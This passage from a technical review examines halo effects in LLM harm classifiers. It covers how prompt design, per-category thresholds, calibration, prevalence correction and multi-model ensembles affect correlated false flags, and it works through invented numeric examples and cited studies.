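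A well-designed chain would give an earlier flag less weight the more often such flags are wrong. Stureborg and colleagues and Kapetanovic and colleagues both found anchoring in LLM judges, so LLMs may not do this unaided.

### The cost of twelve categories

Scoring each category separately multiplies the number of calls but may add little to the cost. Suppose a developer has 100,000 texts, 12 categories and a 500-token policy for each category, within the 400-to-600-token range OpenAI suggests. The next table shows how many tokens the model would have to read.

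| Design | Calls | Input tokens, 100-token posts | Input tokens, 1,000-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 categories in one call | 100,000 | 610 million | 700 million |
| Four calls with three categories each | 400,000 | 640 million | 1,000 million |
| One category per call | 1,200,000 | 720 million | 1,800 million |
| One category and 25 texts per call | 48,000 | 144 million | 1,224 million |

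For short posts, making 12 times as many calls uses only 18% more input tokens, because the policies make up most of the prompt and both designs include each policy once per post. At the Claude Haiku 4.5 price listed by Pipal and colleagues, $1 per million input tokens, separate calls would cost $720 and joint calls $610. Separate calls become relatively expensive when the texts are long or the policies are short. With 20-token definitions and 100-token posts, they would use more than four times as many input tokens as joint calls.

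Output also costs money, especially if the model explains or reasons. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Cost rose less than the number of requests partly because the judges wrote an explanation for every criterion in both modes. On a set of dialogues with ten criteria each, which is closer to a 12-category list, judging them separately cost 2.47 times as much for Gemini.

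Discounts for repeated text also made separate judgments cheaper relative to joint ones. Many providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if recent calls began with the same words. Without this discount, Luna's separate judgments would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint ones. A harm classifier can get the discount by putting the policy before the post, so that all 100,000 calls for a category share the same opening. This order might also weaken a general harm signal.

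The last row of the table shows the cheapest option for short posts. Pipal and colleagues found that six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy when a call contained 100 tweets instead of one. Most of the savings mentioned in their title come from batching texts this way, and a developer can do that and still ask about only one category per call. This resembles the old advice to supervisors to rate everybody on one trait before starting the next.

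Batching has its own risk, because a model's decision on one post may depend on the posts around it. If a mild post always follows a vile one, its scores in every category could shift together. Shuffling the posts separately for each category would prevent this. Batching is also less suitable for live moderation, where posts arrive one at a time.

Checking fewer texts also saves money. OpenAI first runs small classifiers tuned to miss very little, then sends only the relevant content to its more expensive safety model. If such a filter sent on 10% of the short posts, one call per category would take 120,000 calls and 72 million tokens. But a single filter for all harms classifies each post only once, in general terms, and any post it wrongly screens out goes unflagged in all 12 categories.

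### Designs between one call and twelve

A developer can also split the list into a few groups. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a system that makes three calls per post: one for four sexual labels, one for graphic media and self-harm, and one for intolerance, rudeness and threats. The system splits the labels because including ten examples for each of the nine in a single call would have exceeded some models' context limits and exhausted GPU memory.

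Those groups put similar categories together, which is probably the wrong choice for reducing halo. GPT-5's false flags in the Microsoft study were mostly for hate and violence, so these are the categories most worth separating. With 12 categories in four groups of three, only 12 of the 66 possible pairs share a call. A developer could choose the groups so that none of those 12 pairs are closely related, for example by grouping hate with self-harm and illicit advice. But the model could then no longer compare hate with harassment when it decides which of them a post contains.

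Scoring categories in small groups won't fully remove their influence on each other. In the rubric interference study, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the call and 0.36 with eight, so two criteria were enough to produce more than half of the effect seen with eight. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed scores. Grouping unlike categories in the same call is therefore a compromise between cost and independence, and nobody seems to have tested it on harm flags.

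Shuffling the order of the categories takes even less compute, and it stops the same category from always coming last and getting the most false flags. But within each call, the model still has its earlier answers in context, so double false flags can be as common as before.

Shuffling the order can also change individual decisions while average accuracy stays about the same. Chen and colleagues tried five orders in the joint prompt, and performance on each foundation barely changed. But in the rubric interference study, reordering left all of an answer's scores unchanged only 26% of the time with Qwen3-14B.

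Clearer instructions about what a category excludes may matter more for separate calls than for joint ones. If a model reads a cruel insult but can answer only about violence, it may say yes because it has no other way to record that the post is harmful. In a joint call, it can flag the post for harassment and not for violence. If these false flags are common, separate calls would increase over-flagging even though they remove the influence of earlier labels. A developer could check by comparing false violence flags on harassing posts under both methods.

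It could help to follow the format in OpenAI's guide, which recommends that each policy have a section on what doesn't violate it and short examples near the boundary on both sides. A violence policy could state that insults without a threat belong in another category, and include "You're a worthless liar" as an example to leave unflagged. The guide also suggests naming a dominant policy for texts that violate several. That makes sense if the platform takes only one action, but it could suppress correct flags for the other policies.

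Another option is to ask for evidence for each score. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports ratings of ten software platforms on nine dimensions, eight of which correlated with the total score at .93 or more. The paper attributes these correlations to an overall impression from the product demonstrations, although some platforms may simply be better at most things. It recommends separate scoring sessions and specific evidence for each dimension. Developers could similarly require a harm classifier to quote the words that break each rule. If it quotes the same insult for harassment, hate and violence, a reviewer can see that the flags may not be independent.

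Finally, a developer who needs the speed of a single call can train the model to answer as it would in separate ones. The rubric interference study trained each model to match its own one-criterion judgments. After training, Qwen3-8B's joint scores all matched its separate scores on 59% of science answers, up from 22%. On the yes-or-no health criteria, the smaller models improved but Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%. The method also copies any mistakes in the separate judgments, including false flags caused by a general impression that the model forms even when asked about only one category.

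## Can calibration and category thresholds correct it?

Calibration and stricter thresholds can stop a classifier from over-flagging a category, but they don't stop false flags in different categories from falling on the same texts. Methods that adjust all the categories together could help more, though they need much more gold-labelled data. The evidence from harm classifiers comes mainly from Pinterest's system for measuring how much harmful content its users see. Other evidence comes from LLM judges of essays, answers and dialogues, and from classifiers for other kinds of text.

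### A threshold for each category

The simplest correction is a separate threshold for each category. The developer runs the classifier on gold-labelled posts, tries a range of thresholds, and counts the correct and false flags at each. The next table shows these counts for violence in the invented set of 1,000 posts, 100 of which are violent.

| Threshold | Violent posts caught | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
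|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 86 | 57 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

The choice of threshold depends on which errors the developer can tolerate. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and, for each label, kept the one that caught the most real cases while at least 40% of its flags were correct. With a minimum of 70%, the same rule would choose a threshold of 0.7 in the table. The classifier then flags 100 posts, the same as the gold count, so it no longer over-flags violence, but it now misses 30 violent posts.

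*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses 200 labelled examples to choose among separate thresholds for each label, a single threshold for all labels, and a single threshold that makes the average number of predicted labels per text match the gold average. Matching the average can hide errors in opposite directions. In the Microsoft study, GPT-5 over-flagged violence and under-flagged sexual content, so a shared threshold might get the average right and still leave both categories wrong.

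A classifier that only writes a list of violated categories gives the developer no scores to threshold, unless the model's token probabilities are available.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Calibration changes the scores themselves, so that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 for violence really are violent.

Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve for each category:

*P* = σ(*az* + *b*)

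*z* is the log odds of the original score *s*, or ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and σ converts the result back to a probability. The developer chooses the *a* and *b* that make the gold labels most probable. Suppose this gives *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −1.5 for violence. The landlord post's violence score of 0.55 has log odds of 0.20, so the formula gives σ(−1.34), or 0.21, which removes the false flag. Temperature scaling is a simpler version without *b*, so it never moves a score across 0.5. This is why Hu could cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in Safety-Flag without changing any flags.

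Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The developer sorts the gold-labelled posts by score and writes down their labels as ones and zeros. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the developer averages the two, and repeats this until the values never fall. For six posts with labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so the calibrated probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Isotonic regression can fit a curve of any rising shape, but with so few posts it mostly fits noise. The probability of 1 in this example is based on only two posts, which is too few to trust.

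Developers need to check calibration separately for each category. Suppose posts scored 0.8 for harassment are harassing only 60% of the time, while posts scored 0.8 for self-harm always contain self-harm. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled scores look perfectly calibrated. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) warn that pooling hides errors in this way in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*.

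The usual calibration check groups texts with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its share of real cases. For a rare label, nearly all texts score close to zero, so the few positive predictions barely affect the result. Henning and colleagues instead group positive and negative predictions separately and give the two sets equal weight. They found that fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated than LLMs on news topics and medical codes, and they call calibrating LLMs on multi-label tasks an open challenge.

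### Correcting the count

A team that only wants to know how common a harm is can leave the flags alone and correct the total. If *m* is the share of posts flagged, *r* the share of real cases that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, the corrected prevalence is

(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. In the invented set at the original thresholds, the classifier flags 20% of posts for violence. It catches every real case and wrongly flags 100 of the 900 nonviolent posts, or 11.1%. The formula gives (20 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1), or 10%, which is correct.

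*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses the formula. An LLM labels a daily sample of posts, and the system estimates what share of views went to content that breaks each policy. For rare harms, false positives distort this estimate much more than missed cases. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards, and applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

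Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the same correction can stay unbiased when true cases become more or less common. But this requires the judge's errors to depend only on the correct answer, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A halo violates that condition because the false positive rate for violence also depends on how many posts are harassing.

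Suppose that next month the posts that contain only harassment rise from 100 to 300 and the clean posts fall from 800 to 600, while violence stays at 10% of posts. The classifier still wrongly flags violence on 40% of the harassing posts and 7.5% of the clean ones, which makes 165 false flags and 265 flags in total. With last month's false positive rate, the formula gives an estimate of 17.3% for violence, so the rise in harassment would look like a rise in violence even after the correction.

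### Why the false flags stay together

Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps posts in the same order within each category. The rank correlation between violence and harassment scores depends only on those orders, so calibrating each category separately this way does not change it. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may shift the correlation slightly, but it never reverses the order of two posts and does not use the other category's scores.

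This also limits what thresholds can do. A developer who wants to flag 100 posts for violence will flag the 100 with the highest violence scores, whether they calibrate the scores first or only move the threshold.

The next table shows the 800 clean posts from the invented set before and after the developer makes both thresholds stricter.

| | Original thresholds | Stricter thresholds |
|---|---|---|
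| False flags per category | 60 | 20 |
| Posts with both false flags | 40 | 14 |
| Posts with both expected by chance | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Phi | .64 | .69 |

The stricter thresholds are an improvement, because 26 fewer clean posts get both flags. But the remaining false flags are still concentrated on the same posts, and the overlap has risen from about 9 times what chance predicts to 28 times.

Phi, the correlation between flags, rises here but could fall in other data. It depends on where the thresholds cut the scores, even though the rank correlation between the scores stays fixed.

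### What calibration removed from essay scores

Sunkavalli tested calibration on the LLM judges of Portuguese essays as an exploratory addition to the main audit. Sunkavalli compared the judge's scores with human scores on some of the essays, called anchors, to work out an adjustment. The table shows the root-mean-square error in the judge's total score on other essays, relative to the human total, on the 0-to-1,000 scale.

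| Adjustment | Anchor essays | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average difference from humans | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the judge's average difference from humans | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the judge's average difference from humans | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating (a straight-line adjustment) | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile (match the distribution of human scores) | 100 | 178 |

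Ten anchors were enough to get most of the improvement that a simple offset could bring. The offset corrects for a judge's severity, but not for its tendency to overrate some essays and underrate others.

The remaining error is large. The paper's figures imply that the human totals had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have been more accurate than using the uncalibrated judges. For a judge whose scores correlate with human scores at *r*, the best straight-line adjustment leaves an error of 180√(1 − *r*²). At a typical *r* of .51, that is about 155 points, so linear equating had already removed nearly all the error that a straight-line adjustment can remove. More anchors would hardly help. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the human scores rather than the judges.

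The equipercentile method's poor result has a simpler explanation than overfitting, the cause Sunkavalli gives. The method forces a judge's scores to vary as much as human scores. Because the two correlate at only .51, this would produce an error of about 178 points with any number of anchors.

The effect on pass-or-fail decisions was greater. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After an offset based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

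Sunkavalli didn't measure whether calibration changed the halo effect. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores could not have changed it, because every correlation between the scores stays the same.

### Using all the scores together

A correction has to use the harassment score when it adjusts the violence score to separate the flags. This could work because, in the invented set, a violence flag is less reliable when a harassment flag accompanies it. At the original thresholds, 36 of the 56 posts with only a violence flag are violent (64%), compared with 64 of the 144 posts with both flags (44%). Calibrating violence flags alone would give all 200 posts the same probability, 50%.

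The difference is useful for deciding which posts staff should review first. It is too crude for removing flags, because dropping the violence flag from every post with both flags would miss 64 of the 100 violent posts. A developer with category scores could do better by fitting a regression that uses all of them to predict the gold label for violence. If high harassment scores mainly reflect a bad impression of the post, the regression will give them a negative weight. Henik and Tzelgov suggested a similar approach for human ratings, as an alternative to subtracting the overall rating.

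In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025, first presented in 2024) trained a small neural network for this kind of task. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each of 250 simulated IT-support dialogues, with a separate prompt for each question. The questions covered overall satisfaction and qualities such as naturalness and conciseness. The network took the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to all the possible answers and learned from 741 human evaluations to predict how each of 24 annotators would answer.

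When the network used only the question about satisfaction, its error in predicting human satisfaction ratings was 0.80 on a four-point scale, barely better than always guessing the average (0.82). With all nine questions, the error fell to 0.40. The correlation with the human ratings rose from .20 to .40, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower error. Predictions with an error of 0.40 should correlate at .87 or more if both figures describe the whole set. Perhaps the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each annotator. Either way, the other eight answers contained useful information.

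The results don't show that a joint correction reduces halo, and the correction could increase it. In a test with real users, GPT-3.5's answers about redundancy had a correlation of only .03 with the human answers. The network raised this to .28, probably by inferring redundancy from the other answers, much as a supervisor guesses an unseen skill from a general impression. A harm classifier corrected this way might flag violence because the harassment score is high, if the two often occur together in the gold labels. If the annotators had a halo of their own, the network would learn that too.

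*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites LLM-Rubric alongside later work on tying scores to evidence and on using rubrics as training rewards for models.

A newer method, *RAPT* (2026), limits how many labels a text receives. It retrieves similar labelled texts, averages their number of labels, and sets the threshold so that the new text gets about that many. If posts similar to the landlord post had 1.3 labels on average, the method would keep only the highest score, for harassment, and drop the false flags for hate and violence. But a post with three real harms would lose correct flags if most similar posts had only one, and a post with a rare harm might get no flag if most similar posts were clean.

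### Correcting combinations of flags

The prevalence formula can also cover several categories at once. The developer measures how often each combination of gold labels leads to each combination of flags, instead of one false positive rate per category. These rates form a confusion matrix, which the next table shows for the invented set at the original thresholds.

| Gold labels | No flags | Harassment flag only | Violence flag only | Both flags |
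|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Harassment only | 0% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Violence only | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the month with more harassment, the classifier would give no flags to 540 posts, only a harassment flag to 195, only a violence flag to 51, and both to 214. Only clean posts can get no flags, and 90% of them do, so 540 / 0.9 = 600 posts are clean. These account for 15 of the 51 posts with only a violence flag. The other 36 are 60% of the posts that contain only violence, so there are 60 of those. The same steps give 300 posts with only harassment and 40 with both harms. Violence therefore occurs in 100 posts, or 10%, whereas the single-category formula gave 17.3%.

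This corrects the prevalence estimate for the halo, but it doesn't identify which of the 214 posts with both flags are the false positives.

The method also quickly becomes impractical, because each extra category doubles the number of combinations. Six categories give 64 combinations and twelve give 4,096, so a matrix for twelve categories has nearly 17 million entries. Even 100 gold-labelled posts for each combination would mean 409,600 posts, and many combinations would be almost impossible to find. *Multi-Label Quantification* (Moreo, Francisco and Sebastiani, 2022) describes the same problem for classifiers that treat each combination as a single class. Such a classifier has fewer examples of each class to learn from and can never predict a combination missing from its training data.

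Park and Read point out that splitting labels into independent groups makes the problem much smaller. Four groups of three categories have only 32 combinations in total. But a general impression can link every category to every other, so the split would leave out much of the correlation that the developer wants to correct. A possible compromise is to handle each pair of categories separately, which would take 66 small matrices like the one above, each of which leaves out the other ten categories.

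Moreo and colleagues developed two other methods that use relations between labels without a full matrix, and tested them on 15 datasets. When combined with a classifier that also uses those relations, these methods estimated prevalence better than methods that treat each label separately. The experiments tested estimates of totals, so they don't show whether joint methods make individual flags less correlated.

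### Rare categories and new model versions

Every method here needs enough gold-labelled examples of each category. A random sample of 200 posts contains about two examples of a harm that occurs in 1% of posts, which is too few to set a threshold, let alone fit a curve. Estimating a low false positive rate is also difficult. If a classifier raises no false flags on 200 clean posts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, about 15 of every 16 flags would be false for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of posts.

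Posts with both false flags are even rarer. With 200 clean posts instead of 800, a developer using the stricter thresholds would expect only three or four such posts, too few to tell whether a further adjustment had helped.

Pinterest finds more examples of rare harms by sampling posts that its older safety models score as risky. In three policy areas, this made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Pinterest then gives less weight in the estimate to posts that were more likely to be chosen. Dobi and colleagues also recommend estimating error rates on posts sampled in the same way as those being measured, because risky posts may be harder to classify.

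A classifier that misses nearly everything can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that reported no defects in one test of transaction agents, and concludes that without human labels, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. The correction also divides by *r* − *f*, so mistakes in the estimated error rates are magnified more when the classifier is weak. For a rare harm, a 2-point mistake in the false positive rate shifts the result by about 2 points if *r* − *f* is 0.9, but by about 11 if it is 0.18. Fiedler measured 0.18 for an LLM judge marking one model's biology answers and 0.53 for the same judge marking another model's, so reusing error rates across the two would be risky. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction sometimes gave a worse comparison between models than no correction.

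A new version of the classifier can make all of these adjustments out of date. OpenAI warns that custom policies based on its moderation scores may need recalibration because it plans to keep upgrading the model. In Sunkavalli's study, five model version changes shifted the average essay score by 19 to 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. Pinterest keeps the same model version where it can and repeats its gold-label checks after every update.

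A check on average scores can miss a change in the halo effect. Developers who already rerun a gold-labelled set after each update can look for such a change by counting the posts with several false flags, without any extra labelling.

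## Does combining several models or runs help?

Averaging several models can remove many false flags, but the errors that remain are likely to be more correlated across categories, because models share many of their mistakes. Using a different model for each category should weaken that correlation without making the scores in any one category more accurate. Both conclusions rest partly on arithmetic, since nobody seems to have measured false flags across harm categories before and after combining models. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, essays and pairs of chatbot answers, and one study covers harm labels on election posts.

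### Repeating, voting and dividing the work

A developer can run the same model on the landlord post several times and average its scores, but this reduces only errors that vary between runs. If the model mistakes "rat" for hate speech every time, averaging won't remove the error. Averaging should help more if the developer shuffles the categories for each run, because errors that depend on their order will then vary too.

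Asking several different models, and averaging their scores or taking a majority vote on each flag, can also cancel mistakes peculiar to one model.

A developer can instead divide the categories among models, so that one scores hate and another scores violence. Each category still gets only one score, but no single model's overall judgment of the post can affect every score. Lai and colleagues found signs of a weaker halo effect when they divided essay traits among human raters in this way.

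### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose *n* models score the same category, each with an error of variance *s*², and every pair of errors has the correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

(*s*² / *n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *m* independent models it would be *s*² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

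*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent models. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so even hundreds of such models would count as fewer than 1.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

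Unanimous answers were also wrong more often than independent errors would predict. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent. Some of the items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may not have been errors. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

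Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the models' output left the effective number of independent judges between 2.15 and 2.18, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. With one exception, more sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The exception was an unstable method that helped on one dataset and did harm on another.

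*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included a task closer to harm classification, in which judges chose the better of two chatbot answers from a safety dataset. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at .60, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.37 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, less often than the models' average of 71%.

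Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number to 3.11 and the vote's accuracy to 71.3%, a gain of only ten answers in 300. On a general benchmark, the same additions also raised the effective number but lowered the vote's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. The formula describes how much errors cancel in an average, and a weaker model can make the panel's errors more independent while making the panel less accurate.

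### Fewer errors, but more correlated ones

The formula covers one category at a time. To see what combining models does to a halo, suppose each model's error in each category is the sum of three parts:

- an impression of the post that all models share, with a variance of 1
- an impression peculiar to each model, with a variance of 1
- noise that is independent for every model, run and category, with a variance of 2

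Both impressions affect all of a model's categories equally. One model's error then has a variance of 4 in each category. Its errors in two categories have a covariance of 2, so their correlation is 2/4, or 0.5.

Averaging five models leaves the variance from their shared impression at 1, but cuts the variance from each model's own impression to 0.2 and the variance from noise to 0.4. The total error variance falls to 1.6, while the covariance between categories falls only to 1.2, so the correlation rises to 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. It rises because averaging shrinks the noise, which makes errors differ between categories, by a larger proportion than it shrinks the impressions that categories have in common.

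If each category has its own model, the errors on any two categories have only the shared impression in common. Their correlation is 0.25, and the error variance stays at 4.

The next table also shows the number of false flags per 10,000 clean posts. It assumes normally distributed errors and the same threshold in every row, set so that one model falsely flags 5% of clean posts in each category.

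| Design | Error variance | Correlation between two categories' errors | False flags per category | Posts with both false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 4 | 0.50 | 500 | 122 |
| Average of five runs of one model | 2.4 | 0.83 | 169 | 77 |
| Average of five models | 1.6 | 0.75 | 47 | 13 |
| A different model for each category | 4 | 0.25 | 500 | 61 |
| A different panel of five for each category | 1.6 | 0.63 | 47 | 8 |

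At this threshold, averaging five models works much better than giving each category its own model, despite the higher correlation. Averaging leaves 13 posts with two false flags, compared with 61 for separate models. But about 27% of the posts that still have a false flag for one category also have one for the other, compared with 24% for a single model and 12% for separate models.

The advantage can disappear if the developer then lowers the threshold to catch milder harms. If the average of five models again produces 500 false flags per category, about 220 posts will be falsely flagged in both categories, compared with 122 for one model. A platform that removes posts with several flags would then wrongly remove more posts than it would with one model.

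The setup in the last row of the table has the fewest errors but is impractical for a long list of categories. Giving each of twelve categories its own panel of five models would take 60 different models.

A developer can't measure the shared impression from published correlations between models alone. Two models can make the same mistake about violence, perhaps because both misread the same idiom, without any effect on their hate scores. One way to separate the shared impression from such mistakes is to correlate one model's violence errors with another model's hate errors on posts with the same gold labels. This correlation is 0.25 in the invented case. If it were close to zero in real data, dividing the categories among models would remove nearly all the halo.

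### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

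This statistic can't be applied to harm flags, because two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no flag always give the same wrong answer. For flags, it is more useful to measure how often models are wrong on the same texts. Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is more like scoring harm. For typical pairs of models from different companies, the differences from a human rating correlated at about .65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an eccentric rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

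Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two independent models are each right about 90% of yes-or-no flags, they should agree on 82% of them, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agreed on 91% instead, they would exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so the measure would be 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warned that this could undermine juries of LLMs.

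Models of different designs can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of essays, answers and dialogues, and checked how three LLM judges had decided the same cases. The LLMs gave Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of this kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

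The human labels may explain part of this overlap. Where several people had rated the same item, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of Jev's answers may have been defensible. The overlap was smaller on health conversations with yes-or-no criteria, which resemble harm flags more closely. The LLM judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors on those conversations, compared with 24.8% expected. Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges' verdicts into juries, but no jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

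All seven LLMs that Yue and Vance tested over-flagged comments containing "you", which is some direct evidence of a shared mistake in harm classification. A vote among any number of these models would probably keep much of that bias.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains that if all the models are wrong on the same share β of items, no voting method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the items. All 67 models in Chen's main test failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only 2.1%. The effective number of votes also depends on pairwise correlations, so it could overstate a panel's reliability on texts that mislead every model.

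### The case for combining models

The best evidence for voting on harm labels comes from *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, which tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on posts about the 2024 US election. Each model answered true or false for five categories in one call: conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The researchers compared these labels with the majority vote of three crowd workers on 1,000 posts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

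Votes of three models generally agreed with the crowd more than single models did, especially when the three came from different companies. The average kappa was .43 for three-model votes and .38 for single models on hate speech, and .62 and .60 on conspiracy. However, GPT-4o alone reached .46 on hate speech, and the smallest Llama model agreed with the crowd on speculation more than any three-model vote did. Votes of five models agreed with the crowd slightly less than votes of three.

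These gains are modest, and the best trios' results are inflated because the researchers chose the trios on the same posts they used to score them. The study also doesn't report whether voting changed how often false labels for two categories fell on the same post. Every model labelled all five categories together, so each model's votes could reflect its own halo effect. Kappa can rise in each category even as errors become more strongly correlated, as the average of five models in the invented case shows.

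*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated essay scoring (AES), provides some support for dividing the categories among models. The researchers tried 15 open models with many different prompts on 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. The best combination of model and prompt varied across the 103 criteria. For 91 criteria, at least one combination could replace a human rater without lowering agreement within the group of raters. Despite the word "ensembles" in the title, the researchers didn't pool the models' votes.

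That is a best-case result, because combining lowered agreement in about 85% of the tests, each of which tried one combination on one criterion. With so many combinations to choose from, some would look good on a given criterion by luck, so a developer would need to check the chosen one on fresh answers. Agreement could also stay high because a model shared the human raters' mistakes, and the study couldn't rule this out without an agreed set of correct scores.

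Choosing the best model for each category can also lead a developer to use the same model for most of them. In both subjects, Llama 3.3 70B appeared most often among the top performers. If it scored most of the categories, its own overall impression of a text could still link those scores. To reduce halo, the developer may have to accept a slightly less accurate model for some categories. Baumartz and colleagues also tried single-criterion prompts for two of the criteria and saw no clear improvement.

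### Why agreement can't confirm the labels

When several models independently flag a post for both hate and violence, it is tempting to conclude that both harms are there. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a rearranged version of the phi formula that shows the risk. If two models have false positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors correlate at *r*, the share of negative cases that both get wrong is

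*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two classifiers check 1,000 posts, 50 of them violent. Both catch all 50, and each wrongly flags 5% of the rest as violent. With independent errors, they would both wrongly flag about two posts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, that number would rise to about 25, so a third of the 75 posts that both flagged would not be violent.

Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read true-or-false judgments from the activations of 15 open models. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (.26) than in pairs from the same family (.36), but both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8%). With another kind of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The result also depends on each model's own error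 rate, and a model whose errors are less correlated with the first model's may be wrong more often.

The election study shows how agreement among models can mislead. On hate speech, pairs of LLMs had an average kappa of .62 with each other, while single models averaged .38 with the crowd's majority label. The models may have shared mistakes, or the crowd's labels may have been unreliable, since pairs of workers had a kappa of only .32. We can't tell which from the models' agreement. The researchers still used the best trios to label nearly 100,000 posts, and about 60% received at least one label. If the models share a halo effect, some of the co-occurrence between election harms in these labels will come from that effect.

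Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without gold labels. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for a tendency to answer yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset.

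A developer could similarly ask whether the landlord post contains a threat and, in a separate call, whether it is free of threats. But a model biased strongly enough against the post might answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Those answers would be consistent but wrong, and other models with the same bias would give the same answers.
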